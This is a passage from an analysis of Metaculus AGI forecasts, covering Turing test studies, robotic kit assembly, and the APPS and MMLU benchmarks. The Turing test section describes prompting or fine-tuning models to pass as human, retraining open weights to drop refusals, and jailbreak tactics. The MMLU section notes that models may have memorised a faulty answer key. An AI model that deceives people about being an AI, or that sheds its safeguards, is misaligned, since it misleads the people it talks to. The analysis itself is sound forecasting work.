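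The researchers gave some of the models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others got a prompt with only some background on the Turing test they were in and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human over 1,023 games, where 50% means that interrogators couldn't tell the difference.

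| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, judges took GPT-4.5 for human more often than they did the actual humans. It would meet question 11861's pass mark, since judges chose it over the only confederate in well over half of their verdicts. The test falls short of the question's other conditions, because the conversations lasted five minutes and the judges were students and paid volunteers.

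It is also unclear how hard the judges tried. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One commenter on Manifold pointed out that anyone who picks the AI as the human more than half the time is doing worse than chance. In a comment on the forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a user who tried the online version described asking both witnesses how many words were in the question. The AI answered eight and stuck to it when challenged, while the human correctly answered nine and sounded annoyed at being asked again. Newer models are much less likely to make that mistake, but expert judges would know tricks that work on current models.

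Jones and Bergen found some support for this. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions. Few did either, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the tactics worked or whether better interrogators happened to choose them. But participants who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were not consistently better at spotting the AI. This only slightly weakens the case that expertise matters, because using a chatbot every day doesn't make a student an expert on how chatbots fail.

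The longest tests in the study lasted 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific and didn't let them finish early, which nearly tripled the number of messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

GPT-5's result is lower than GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific participants, but both the model and the time limit had changed. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because both studies used the same model. Its rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%. That drop could easily be chance. With samples this small, a difference at least as large would appear about one time in nine if the extra time had no effect. Interrogators also did better against LLaMa in longer conversations in the five-minute games, but the number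 of messages had no effect on accuracy in the 15-minute games.

If the drop is real, it gives a rough idea of how a two-hour test could affect the score. Going from five minutes to 15 triples the time, and two hours is almost two further triplings. If LLaMa lost nine points with each one, it would score below 40%. This extrapolates from only two results, for a model that was already old in 2026, but it shows why success at 15 minutes doesn't guarantee success at two hours.

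Whether 40% would be enough for 11861 depends on the number of confederates. With one confederate, the AI fails because fewer than half of the judges rate it above that person. With five, each judge needs to rate only one of them below the AI, which would happen 92% of the time if the judge's five comparisons were independent. They aren't independent, because a judge who has identified the AI will put it last whoever the others are, and in the worst case the figure stays at 40%. Experts are probably more likely than laypeople to identify the AI this decisively. Even so, the organisers' choice of panel could decide whether a borderline system passes.

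In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more, expert interrogators and rewards for accuracy as future work. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a session under the bet's rules takes at least 72 hours of interviews, which is little by the standards of AI research. A user on the *AGI When?* page asked when the real tests would take place, and another replied that none seemed to be planned. If that remains so, the date for 11861 will depend at least as much on when someone organises a proper test as on what models can do.

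### Models that won't pretend to be human

One objection to using the Turing test as a milestone is that judges may identify an AI for reasons unrelated to its ability. Companies train their models to be honest about being AI and to refuse certain requests. A judge could ask whether the partner is human, or ask for something that most people would say but a commercial model wouldn't. One commenter on Manifold argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet however capable AI becomes. The same commenter thought Kapor might still concede if he believed that AI could pass but had been trained not to.

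Superhuman ability can also reveal that a system is an AI. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) adapted Barnett's test as its definition of AGI, raising the share of confederates that the AI must beat to a third. It warned that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become highly capable and economically valuable. A commenter on the forum version, *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, added that an AI could also pass the test but have little economic effect because of regulation or high running costs. Jones and Bergen found signs of the problem Samotsvety described. Interrogators were unusually accurate when they chose a witness as human because that witness didn't know something, so a model has to feign ignorance to pass.

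The usual reply is that developers can tune a system for the test. Jones and Bergen accept that a language model with no instructions would fail for the trivial reason that it admits to being an AI. But a written persona was enough to change that, and they argue that fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the desired behaviour, could produce the same result without one. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. LLaMa's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone with enough computing power can retrain it to drop its refusals without any company's permission.

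This reply is convincing for honesty and refusals in short conversations, but less so for two hours with experts, who could keep returning to whatever the persona covers badly. Bergen says in the same release that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do it. In the study, people worked that out for them by writing the persona. A team preparing for 11861 could write a much better persona, have its own experts test the model, and retrain the model to fix whatever gave it away.

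Tuning is less straightforward for the general AI question. Question 11861 accepts a system built solely to impersonate people, but the general AI question requires the same unified system to also build the model car and pass the exams. If a company retrained a copy of its model to lie during the two-hour test and used the original for everything else, a strict administrator could count them as two systems. Honesty training could therefore delay general AI by this definition even after a specialised system had passed the Turing test, which is one more reason to expect the general AI date to be later.

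## Robotic assembly of a model car

Unlike the Turing test, the second criterion in the general AI question requires a body. The system must have "general robotic capabilities", such as being able to assemble a 1:8 scale kit of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979. The finished model is a little over half a metre long. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the criterion as it stood on 26 February 2026, with a link to the assembly guides of De Agostini, a publisher that sells such kits in instalments.

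The robot has to assemble the model car on its own from human-readable instructions, and one demonstration is enough to meet the criterion. The criterion sets no time limit or minimum success rate, and it doesn't forbid practising on the same kit.

As with "reliably pass" in the Turing test, the evidence required is too weak to establish the ability described. Suppose a laboratory has people steer robot arms through every step of the Ferrari kit hundreds of times, trains a model on the recordings, and then films the robot building that kit alone. The film would hardly show general robotic capabilities, and the robot may never have used the instructions. Administrators could reasonably accept or reject the film, and accepting it would give a much earlier date.

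### What makes the kit hard

These kits contain small screws, thin tubes and many parts that look alike. The robot has to use a diagram to work out which part comes next, turn it the right way round, hold it in place and fasten it, often with a tool in the other hand. A part fitted backwards may not cause trouble until twenty steps later, when other parts cover it.

The number of steps alone makes the task difficult. As an illustration, if the kit takes 300 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the model, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about one kit in 20. To finish half of them, it would have to average no more than one uncorrected mistake in about 430 steps.

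Few robots are that dependable even at a single repeated motion. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. If each step succeeded at that rate, a robot would complete the 300-step kit 16% of the time. The kit's steps also differ from one another far more than napkin folds do.

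Speed matters much less. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. If a person needs 50 hours to build the kit, a robot five times slower would need about ten days of continuous work, which the criterion allows.

### The nearest substitutes

Metaculus doesn't seem to have a separate question on building the model car, so this criterion can't be checked strictly. It does have other questions on robots, including a series of ten named after Epoch AI. The forecaster exmateriae, in *Questions by exmateriae*, has written others on subjects from drone deliveries to robot dogs in war zones. The closest of exmateriae's questions to assembly is when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. In December 2026, the median answer from 16 forecasters was August 2032. Meeting the general AI criteria doesn't require building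 a house, so that date can be later than the composite's without contradicting it.

Three other questions are nearer to the model car.

Metaculus's *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* (question 404) is about a much easier kind of assembly, since bricks snap together without tools and the robot only has to match a small child. A robot that could build the Ferrari could almost certainly build LEGO at that level. But "parity" suggests a comparison with children, which a laboratory that had built the Ferrari might never make, so building the Ferrari wouldn't guarantee that this question had resolved. Because the LEGO task is so much easier, its date should be well before the general AI date, and finding that it is would be only weak evidence that the forecasts agree.

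Metaculus question 43263, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, is the most similar, since it also involves assembling a complicated object. A PC has far fewer parts than a large model kit, but its flexible cables have to reach awkward places inside a case. The question isn't nested because a laboratory could build the Ferrari with a robot that isn't for sale or that can't handle cables.

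Metaculus also asks when someone will develop a "reliable and general household robot". A similarly titled market on Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, indicates what that involves. It requires a robot that does chores very reliably and copes with the range of tasks and surroundings found in American homes. A pair of arms bolted to a workbench could build the model Ferrari but be unable to make a bed, so a household robot isn't a prerequisite for the assembly task either.

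A lenient administrator might treat the PC as similar enough to the model car. The first robot to build a PC in a laboratory could then meet the robotics criterion well before question 43263 resolves.

### Comparing the dates

The autumn 2025 figures for LEGO and the household robot come from the forecasts listed beside Metaculus's *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), a question about changing a baby's nappy. The table pairs each robot question with the general AI forecast nearest to it in time.

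| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO, autumn 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 30 March 2027 | 7 January 2030 | 219 |
| Household robot, autumn 2025 | 24 April 2029 | August 2032 | June 2038 | 53 |
| General AI, 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | about 1,800 |
| Personal computer, June 2026 | – | 13 August 2030 | – | 19 |
| General AI, mid-2026 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | about 1,900 |

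The latest median forecast for general AI, recorded on 6 December 2026, is 15 April 2030. That is four months before the PC date and 28 months before the household robot date. Taken literally, these dates mean that general AI, including robotics, will probably arrive before shops sell a robot that can build a computer. But the PC forecast was recorded six months before the general AI forecast, and the household robot forecast more than a year before it.

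The PC inversion disappears when the forecasts being compared were made closer together in time. Metaculus's mid-2026 general AI forecast, made some time between mid-May and late July, has a median 12 weeks after the PC median. The general AI median fell by 21 months between the end of March and mid-2026, but by only about seven more by December.

If the PC median has moved at least four months earlier since June, the two dates are still in order. A few new forecasts could move it that far, because with 19 forecasters the newest five have more than half of the weight. If nobody has updated since June, the two dates appear out of order, but this reflects neglect of the PC question more than anyone's view of robots.

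In autumn 2025, the median forecast for general AI was ten months later than the median for the household robot, and its upper quartile was seven years later, so both were in the right order. But general AI's lower quartile was October 2028, about six months before the household robot's, which is the wrong order. An early November reading listed beside Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) puts the household robot's lower quartile at 6 March 2029 and its median at April 2032, which narrows the gap between the lower quartiles to about five months.

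The disagreement is small. If the household forecast rose evenly from zero at the time of the reading to 25% in April 2029, the probability by October 2028 was about 21%, compared with 25% for general AI. One person could hold both figures without contradiction, since a laboratory robot might assemble the model car while household robots were still unreliable.

By December 2026 the household forecast from autumn 2025 was clearly out of date. The probability on Metaculus's *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, which asks about a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs under $20,000, rose from 45–50% in autumn 2025 to 74% by July 2026. Whatever made users more hopeful about that robot should also have made them more hopeful about the household one. The median date for general AI moved 38 months earlier between October 2025 and December 2026. If the household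 median moved about three quarters as much, it matched the composite by December.

The LEGO dates are in the expected order, but oddly, the forecast's lower quartile was already in the past in autumn 2025. The same was true in December 2024, when the lower quartile was 15 June 2024 and the median 18 September 2026. Users may have thought that a robot had already qualified without anyone noticing, but more likely, many of them hadn't returned to the question for years. If no robot had qualified by the end of October 2025, spreading the probability on earlier dates proportionally over later ones moves the median from March 2027 to about the end of 2028, still more than four years before the general AI median of the time.

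### How much "commercially available" and "reliable" add

A robot becomes commercially available some time after it first works, so the PC forecast includes a delay that the model-car criterion doesn't. If that delay is always one year, a median of August 2030 for commercial availability implies a median of August 2029 for the first laboratory demonstration, four months before the December composite. Any delay longer than eight months would put the dates in order.

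Delays longer than that are common in robotics. Rivière and Denain describe an uncut one-hour video in which a humanoid from the company Figure sorts packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but they knew of no real deployment of that skill. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that picks and stows goods in working warehouses, was officially still in testing a year before their review.

The delay could be short if the PC builder runs on equipment that factories already buy. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 but only 16,000 humanoids. New software for an ordinary arm can reach customers quickly, while a new kind of hand has to go into production first.

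Requiring the robot to be reliable probably adds more time. A robot that gets 99% of steps right would finish a 300-step kit about once in 20 attempts. Its owners would have even odds of filming at least one success in 14 attempts, and that film would meet the general AI criterion. A customer who wanted the robot to succeed 19 times out of 20 would need one that makes a single uncorrected mistake in about 5,800 steps, an error rate nearly 60 times lower. Reaching that rate would take about six years if engineers halved the error rate every year, or two years if they halved it every four months.

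The 300 steps are invented, and real mistakes aren't independent, but succeeding dependably at any long task should still be much harder than succeeding once. That difference could easily account for the 28 months between the December composite and the old household date. Forecasts can be much later when a robot has to be both safe and on sale. The nappy question's median in autumn 2025 was July 2041.

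These allowances don't prove that the composite date is late enough. The model car task is easier than the PC task in that it has no sales requirement and one success is enough, but it's harder in that the car has many more small parts. If the extra parts add two years and the lack of a sales requirement takes off one, a correct PC forecast of August 2030 would put the model car in August 2031, and the December composite would be too early.

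### What robots could assemble in 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on defined tasks, using a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". They left out robots that follow a fixed script or that people control remotely, which excludes most of the machines now in factories. They rated none of the three assembly tasks above the second step.

Assembling IKEA furniture received the lowest rating. The robot had to build a dressing table or something comparable within four times the time a person takes, without having trained on that furniture model. The closest attempt came from Berkeley, where a robot positioned the planks of a simple shelf while a person drove in all the screws. The robot worked with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip. Robots' ability to use tools and work with parts of different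 shapes, which the Ferrari kit requires throughout, remained unproven.

The reviewers rated connecting the cables inside a PC one step higher, at "significant limits in lab". They assumed the other components were already mounted, so this is only part of what question 43263 asks. No robot had tried the whole task. On easy-to-reach ports, one research system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL used humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs and claimed 99% reliability at human speed. That is impressive because flexible cables twist and sag, but the workspace was open and the job was always the same.

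Precise insertion of small objects got the same rating. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence took about five times as long as a person to turn a key in a lock. One from ByteDance threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time. Neither company showed its robot doing the same with an unfamiliar lock or shoe. Rivière and Denain call this lack of transfer to new objects and settings the main bottleneck in robotics.

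Transfer matters less for one filmed assembly of one kit, because the criterion, unlike the IKEA task, doesn't rule out training on the kit. Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of recorded practice each for most of a set of household challenges that included the key. At nine hours per step, 300 steps would take 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half of one operator's working time. The real figure could be much lower, since many steps in a kit are alike. A well-funded laboratory could afford to record that much practice, but the robot succeeded in only about 52% of attempts at those challenges, far below what a long assembly requires.

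The challenges also show how fast the field was moving. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the challenges says he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but within months robots learned to do both from more recordings of people steering them through the tasks.

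Progress since the review is harder to measure. Metaculus users listed two releases from April 2026, a steerable robot model from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, as reasons to expect a PC-building robot sooner. They listed the need for millimetre precision with several components at once as a reason to expect it later, and the same difficulty applies to the Ferrari.

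### Is robotics the limiting criterion?

Alvin Ånestrand, who writes about AI forecasts, argued in February 2025 that robotic assembly would probably be the last criterion to be met. Language models were close to the required exam average, which left coding and robotics furthest from being met, and coding ability was improving very fast while robotics lagged. He allowed that coding might come last instead if errors in the benchmark kept even excellent programs below 90%. He also noted that AI might be able to do every purely intellectual task before any robot could build the car, so the question's date could be later than the arrival of what many people mean by AGI.

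The evidence from 2026 supports him on ability. A year after he wrote, the best robot at furniture assembly still held planks while a person used the screwdriver. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as early, and Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports the index's finding that robots failed roughly 88% of household tasks. Those tasks resemble the household question more than the model car question, but no robotics result had come as close to its threshold as language models had come to theirs on exams.

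His conclusion is weaker as a claim about which criterion will be met last. A laboratory has to pass the robotics test only once, and it can use any hardware and make as many attempts as it likes. A company with a capable robot has good reason to film it building something difficult, but it is possible that no one will have organised the Turing test by then.

If Ånestrand is right, the general AI date is mostly a forecast about robots. The December 2026 median then implies at least a 50% chance that a robot will have built the car by mid-April 2030. If there is an 80% chance, given that a robot has built the car, that one system meets all the other requirements by then, the chance that a robot has built the car has to be 62.5% for the overall chance to be 50%.

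That is optimistic beside the robot forecasts, but possible. The PC forecast of June 2026 gave a 50% chance of a robot on sale by August 2030, and a laboratory version should come sooner. On Manifold, *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* stood at 40% in November 2025. Despite the title, the market resolves on whether robots on sale in December 2030 can assemble most of the packages that IKEA intends for one person to build. Its rules explicitly allow a robot trained for the job that never looks at the instructions. The 40% estimate predates the more hopeful forecasts of 2026, and assembling a single kit in a laboratory is much easier than assembling most of those packages.

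The requirement for one unified system could still delay the composite after a robot has built the car. In many robots, one model already controls the arms while a language model follows the plan. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tested this arrangement in 2026 by having language models supervise a separate program that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. The pair did worse than the arm program alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap, and the strongest ones helped on tasks that the arm program couldn't do by itself. A pair like that could soon be good enough to follow an instruction booklet, and administrators would then have to decide whether it counts as one system.

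## The coding and exam benchmarks

The general AI question's other two criteria need no judges or robot. Each is a score on a public set of problems, so anyone with access to a model can run the test and count the right answers. Errors in the benchmarks and a shortage of published results still complicate comparing these forecasts with the composite.

### What APPS measures

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 programming problems from websites where programmers practise and compete. Each problem describes a task in ordinary English, in 293 words on average, and the model has to write a Python program that does the task. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing. The researchers sorted the problems into three levels using the websites' difficulty ratings.

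| Level | Kind of problem | Problems in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Solvable with a year or two of experience, such as counting the vowels in a string | 1,000 |
| Interview | Typical of technical job interviews, such as searching a tree or a graph | 3,000 |
| Competition | Typical of the hardest school and university contests | 1,000 |

Only the interview level matters for the general AI question. The required score is a "top-1 strict accuracy" of at least 90%. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test case, where a test case is an input paired with the output that the program should produce:

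strict accuracy = problems whose program passes all its test cases / all problems

A program that passes 20 of its 21 test cases scores nothing, which greatly lowers weak models' scores. GPT-Neo, the best model overall in the 2021 tests, passed about 10% of the test cases on interview problems but solved only 0.57% of the problems.

"Top-1" means the model submits one program per problem, while "top-5" means it submits five and the best one counts. OpenAI's Codex solved about 4% of the introductory problems with one attempt per problem and 25% with a thousand.

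A system therefore has to solve at least 2,700 of the 3,000 interview problems completely, with one program for each. In 2021, GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 test problems. One was an interview problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought the model might have memorised the answer.

### The coding forecasts compared

The closest separate forecast is Metaculus question 7398 (2021), which asks for the date when an AI first gets more than 80% of competition-level problems right with one attempt at each. The question opened about a month after APPS came out and uses the same terms, so it presumably refers to the benchmark's competition level.

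A system could meet the composite's coding criterion without resolving question 7398, as it would if it solved 92% of interview problems and 60% of competition problems. Differences of that size are normal. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists scores of 55% at interview level and 23% at competition level for GPT-4 combined with CodeChain, a method in which the model revises its own programs over several rounds. Question 7398 is therefore probably harder to meet, despite its lower percentage, and its date could be later than the composite's without contradiction.

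It was in fact much earlier.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at competition level, 22 February 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 28 February 2027 | 24 November 2029 | 139 |
| General AI, 22 February 2025 | 10 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 18 April 2038 | about 1,500 |
| 80% at competition level, autumn 2025 | 27 September 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 21 February 2030 | 141 |
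| General AI, 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | about 1,800 |

The general AI forecast is later at all three points in both pairs, so the forecasts are consistent by a wide margin. In February 2025 the coding forecast gave roughly a 44% chance by 10 October 2026, the date by which the community gave general AI a 25% chance. Even if general AI required the competition score, these forecasts implied only a 57% chance of general AI by that date if an AI had reached the score by then. The same calculation for the Turing test gave more than 90%, so forecasters evidently didn't expect coding to be what would delay general AI.

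The latest composite median, 15 April 2030, doesn't change this. The autumn 2025 coding forecast already put the chance by that date above 75%, and a year of further progress should have raised that chance.

Group 12268, Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022), covers the introductory problems. Forecasters predict the best score in each year from 2022 to 2025, whereas for the composite they predict a date. It isn't nested either, because solving 90% of interview problems doesn't logically guarantee any particular score on introductory ones. A system that solved the harder problems and failed the easier ones would still be very strange. Every model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and every one with scores by level in the 2025 survey, did better on the introductory problems.

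In March 2025 Metaculus showed a forecast score of 91.6% on the easy problems, presumably for the end of that year. Forecasters thus gave at least an even chance to a score above 90% by a date when they gave general AI well under a 25% chance, so these forecasts are also in the right order.

### How close the published coding scores are

Taken at face value, the published scores are far below 90%. The best interview-level result in the survey is 55%, from GPT-4 with CodeChain. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, cites a much lower score of 22% for GPT-4 on APPS. He guessed that OpenAI's later model o3 would exceed 50% because it had scored 72% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with GPT-4's 22%. That benchmark tests whether models can repair real software faults.

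These numbers come from old models. Much of the recent work on APPS compares training and prompting methods, often on models small enough for a university to retrain. One set of results in the survey comes from models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Such results show whether a method helps, but are almost useless for judging whether the best model can solve 2,700 interview problems.

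The benchmark-results website Wizwand listed a record of 91.2% on "APPS" in June 2026. That would meet the composite's threshold if the score covered the interview problems, but the entry doesn't specify a level. The same list has 82% for "APPS Intermediate" and 2.6% for "APPS Interview", which may be two names for one level. The 82% is a "pass rate", which could mean the share of test cases passed, a much easier measure than strict accuracy. The highest entry for competition problems is 38%, less than half of what question 7398 requires.

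The answer to a question about a published score can depend on which publication the administrators use. Metaculus resolved the question on the introductory group at 7.08% for one year and 54.5% for another. The second figure matches the survey's score for GPT-3.5 with CodeChain, but GPT-4 scored 71.1% with the same method. If the 54.5% did come from CodeChain, the administrators may have had a good reason to pass over the higher score. The survey's overall figures don't fit the scores by level for either model, so the researchers may have tested the models on different selections of problems.

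Faulty test cases add uncertainty in both directions. If a problem has few tests, a wrong program can pass them all by luck. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced a rival set of problems, lists APPS among the benchmarks with many such false positives. Hendrycks and colleagues had put the rate below 1%, but the two assessments needn't conflict. Hendrycks's team looked at problems with two test cases, checked GPT-Neo's programs for the 12 it had passed, and found that eight were wrong. Those eight are two thirds of the passes but under 1% of the roughly 890 such problems, because the model had failed nearly all of them.

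This kind of luck matters less for a strong system because most of its passing programs are correct. But its wrong programs are probably nearly right, so a larger share of them will pass. Overall, lucky passes make 90% somewhat easier to reach.

Tests that reject correct programs have the opposite effect and could matter more. Suppose a system writes a correct program for 97% of interview problems, but 8% of the problems have tests that no correct program passes. It would score about 89% and fail. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS had no such problems because its tests came from websites whose many users would have noticed them. But each website had its own system for judging answers, and the researchers replaced these with a single one.

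*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows that some problems in another benchmark, CodeContests, have several valid answers but tests that accept only one. A correct program passes these tests only if it happens to give the answer in the file. CodeContests also has errors from its machine-generated tests, so its error rate doesn't carry over to APPS. But if even a tenth of the interview problems in APPS have tests that reject valid answers, it becomes almost impossible to meet the 90% requirement by writing good programs.

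### MMLU and its answer key

The exam criterion uses MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that people without special training averaged 34.5% and estimates that experts in each subject would average 89.8%. The largest GPT-3 model scored almost 20 points above guessing. The composite requires a 90% average, which is close to the estimated average for experts who each answer questions in their own subject.

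Many of MMLU's questions came from textbooks and websites, and the copying introduced mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, tracing them to their original source where they could. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Some are too vague to answer, and others have two correct options or none. In the worst cases the answer key is wrong, so a system that answers correctly loses the point. In one virology question, for example, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

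The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. The table gives the number of faulty questions among the 100 checked, the number with a wrong answer in the key, and the highest score a system can get if it always chooses the true answer when there is one. To reach that score, the system must also work out what every vague question means and guess right wherever the options are defective.

| Subject | Faulty questions | Wrong answer in the key | Highest truthful score |
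|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 67% |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | 97% |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 79% |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 98% |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 2 | 98% |
| Business ethics | 14 | 0 | 100% |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 | 99% |
| Global facts | 12 | 5 | 95% |
| Abstract algebra | 9 | 6 | 94% |

In nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, the experts found no errors at all.

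These figures matter because the general AI question used to require at least 75% in every subject, as well as the 90% average. In virology, a system that knew everything and answered truthfully could have scored at most 67% on the checked questions, and about 62% with ordinary luck on the defective ones. Gema and colleagues examined the results of ten leading models, which scored 55% to 60% in virology but 86% to 93% on its sound questions alone.

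The sample is large enough to make this a problem for the whole subject. MMLU has 166 virology questions, so a score of 75% allows at most 41 misses. The experts found 33 wrong answer keys in the 100 questions they checked. For 75% to be reachable by answering correctly, the other 66 could contain at most eight more, but the same error rate would give about 22. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about virology, so the exact number is uncertain, but the count of 33 would have to be much too high for 75% to be reachable this way.

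College chemistry was nearly as bad. The experts checked all 100 of its questions, and a system that answered truthfully could be marked right on at most 79. It could make only four mistakes of its own and still pass. The leading models of 2024 scored between 64% and 76% on the sound chemistry questions, which means many of their wrong answers were real mistakes.

A system could still have passed in virology by reproducing the mistakes in the answer key. MMLU has been public since 2020, and a model trained on its answers may repeat them. Gema and colleagues found signs of this in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. A 75% minimum in virology would have favoured a model that had memorised the answer key over one that worked out the correct answers.

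Faulty questions affect the average score much less. Only 1.42% of all MMLU questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a system that always gave the true answer would score about 97% with ordinary luck on the questions with other faults. Even a system that scored nothing on the faulty questions could reach 90% by answering 96% of the sound ones correctly.

### How the composite's exam criterion changed

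The 75% minimum in the definition that Manifold copied no longer applies. Ånestrand still quoted it as part of the general AI question on 4 February 2025, but Longterm Wiki's copy from 26 February 2026 has only the 90% average, as does its *Metaculus AGI Question* from 15 March. Metaculus therefore removed the minimum between February 2025 and February 2026, and brought the question's closing date forward in the same period. The most likely reason for removing the minimum is that errors in the virology answer key made it nearly impossible to meet without memorising them.

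Barnett's question had been revised before. It opened in August 2020, nine months before APPS existed and shortly before the MMLU paper appeared, so the coding criterion must have been added later, and the exam criterion probably was too.

Removing a requirement cannot make the composite's event happen later. A careful forecaster who had read about virology in early 2025 should have put substantial probability on very late dates, or assumed that the administrators would be lenient. Metaculus reported only a 1.7% probability of a date after 2199 at the time, so few people seem to have taken the minimum literally. Removing it therefore probably had little effect on the published median, though it made the criterion much more sensible.

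### The exam question that resolved

The separate forecast on MMLU is Metaculus question 5276, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields of expertise* (isinlor, 2020). Metaculus has resolved it, giving 20 June 2025 as the date of the event.

The title of question 5276 contains no threshold, but the question most likely required both a 90% average and a 75% minimum. The composite's exam criterion combined the two at the time, and it shares the phrase "diverse fields of expertise" with the title. OpenAI also reported an average above 90% for its model o1 in 2024, so if a 90% average had been enough, the question would have resolved with a date in that year.

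If question 5276 kept its minimum of 75% in every subject, it is stricter than the composite's current exam criterion, which requires only a 90% average. The two thresholds matched until Metaculus dropped the minimum from the composite. After that, a system with a 90% average but only 60% in virology could meet the composite's criterion and fail question 5276, so the question was no longer nested in the composite. However, question 5276 had already resolved by autumn 2025. Any system that meets its requirements also meets the composite's exam criterion, so on this reading Metaculus's own ruling implies that the exam criterion has already been met.

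It is less clear how any system could have reached 75% in virology. The checked sample had 33 questions with wrong answers in the key, and a system would have had to give the same wrong answer on at least eight of them, or about 13 with ordinary luck on the other questions. A newer model could have memorised enough of the key. The administrators may also have accepted a score on corrected questions, on which 2024 models were already well above 75%.

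The forecasts from the last months before the resolution were odd.

| Reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | After 2039 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2025 | 5 November 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 5 September 2026 | 0.9% | 86 |
| Late August 2025 | 8 December 2024 | 21 November 2025 | 3 April 2027 | 6.7% | 90 |
| Final forecast | – | 18 August 2025 | – | – | 91 |

All of these medians are years earlier than any general AI median from 2025, so forecasters clearly expected the benchmarks to be met first. Oddly, in early July, Metaculus forecasters put nearly half of the probability on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some of that probability came from old forecasts that nobody had updated. But it was also reasonable, because a system might already have met the thresholds without an administrator recognising it. This had in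 fact happened, and the event was dated 20 June.

On Metaculus, the chance of a date after 2039 rose from 0.9% in July to 6.7% in late August. Probably nobody changed their mind about AI's ability to pass exams that summer. A single user could have caused nearly all of the rise. With 90 forecasts, Metaculus's recency formula gives the newest one almost 6% of the weight, so one newcomer who put everything after 2039 would lift the figure from 0.9% to about 6.6%. That person would probably have thought that the faulty key made the threshold unreachable, or that nobody would ever publish the scores for each subject.

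Metaculus also ran group 11676 on the average MMLU score. *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* asked for the best result ("state of the art") on 30 June of each year. Forecasters at the company Hypermind had answered the same questions and badly underestimated the 2022 result of 67.5%. Metaculus users did better on one of the later dates, when their median in *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6% and the result was 86.4%. In March 2025, a list of related forecasts beside Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) showed 94.6%, presumably for June 2025.

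The composite's criterion allows models trained specifically on MMLU data, but the group doesn't count them. This difference has no practical effect on the check because published averages are already above 90%.

### Abilities that nobody documents

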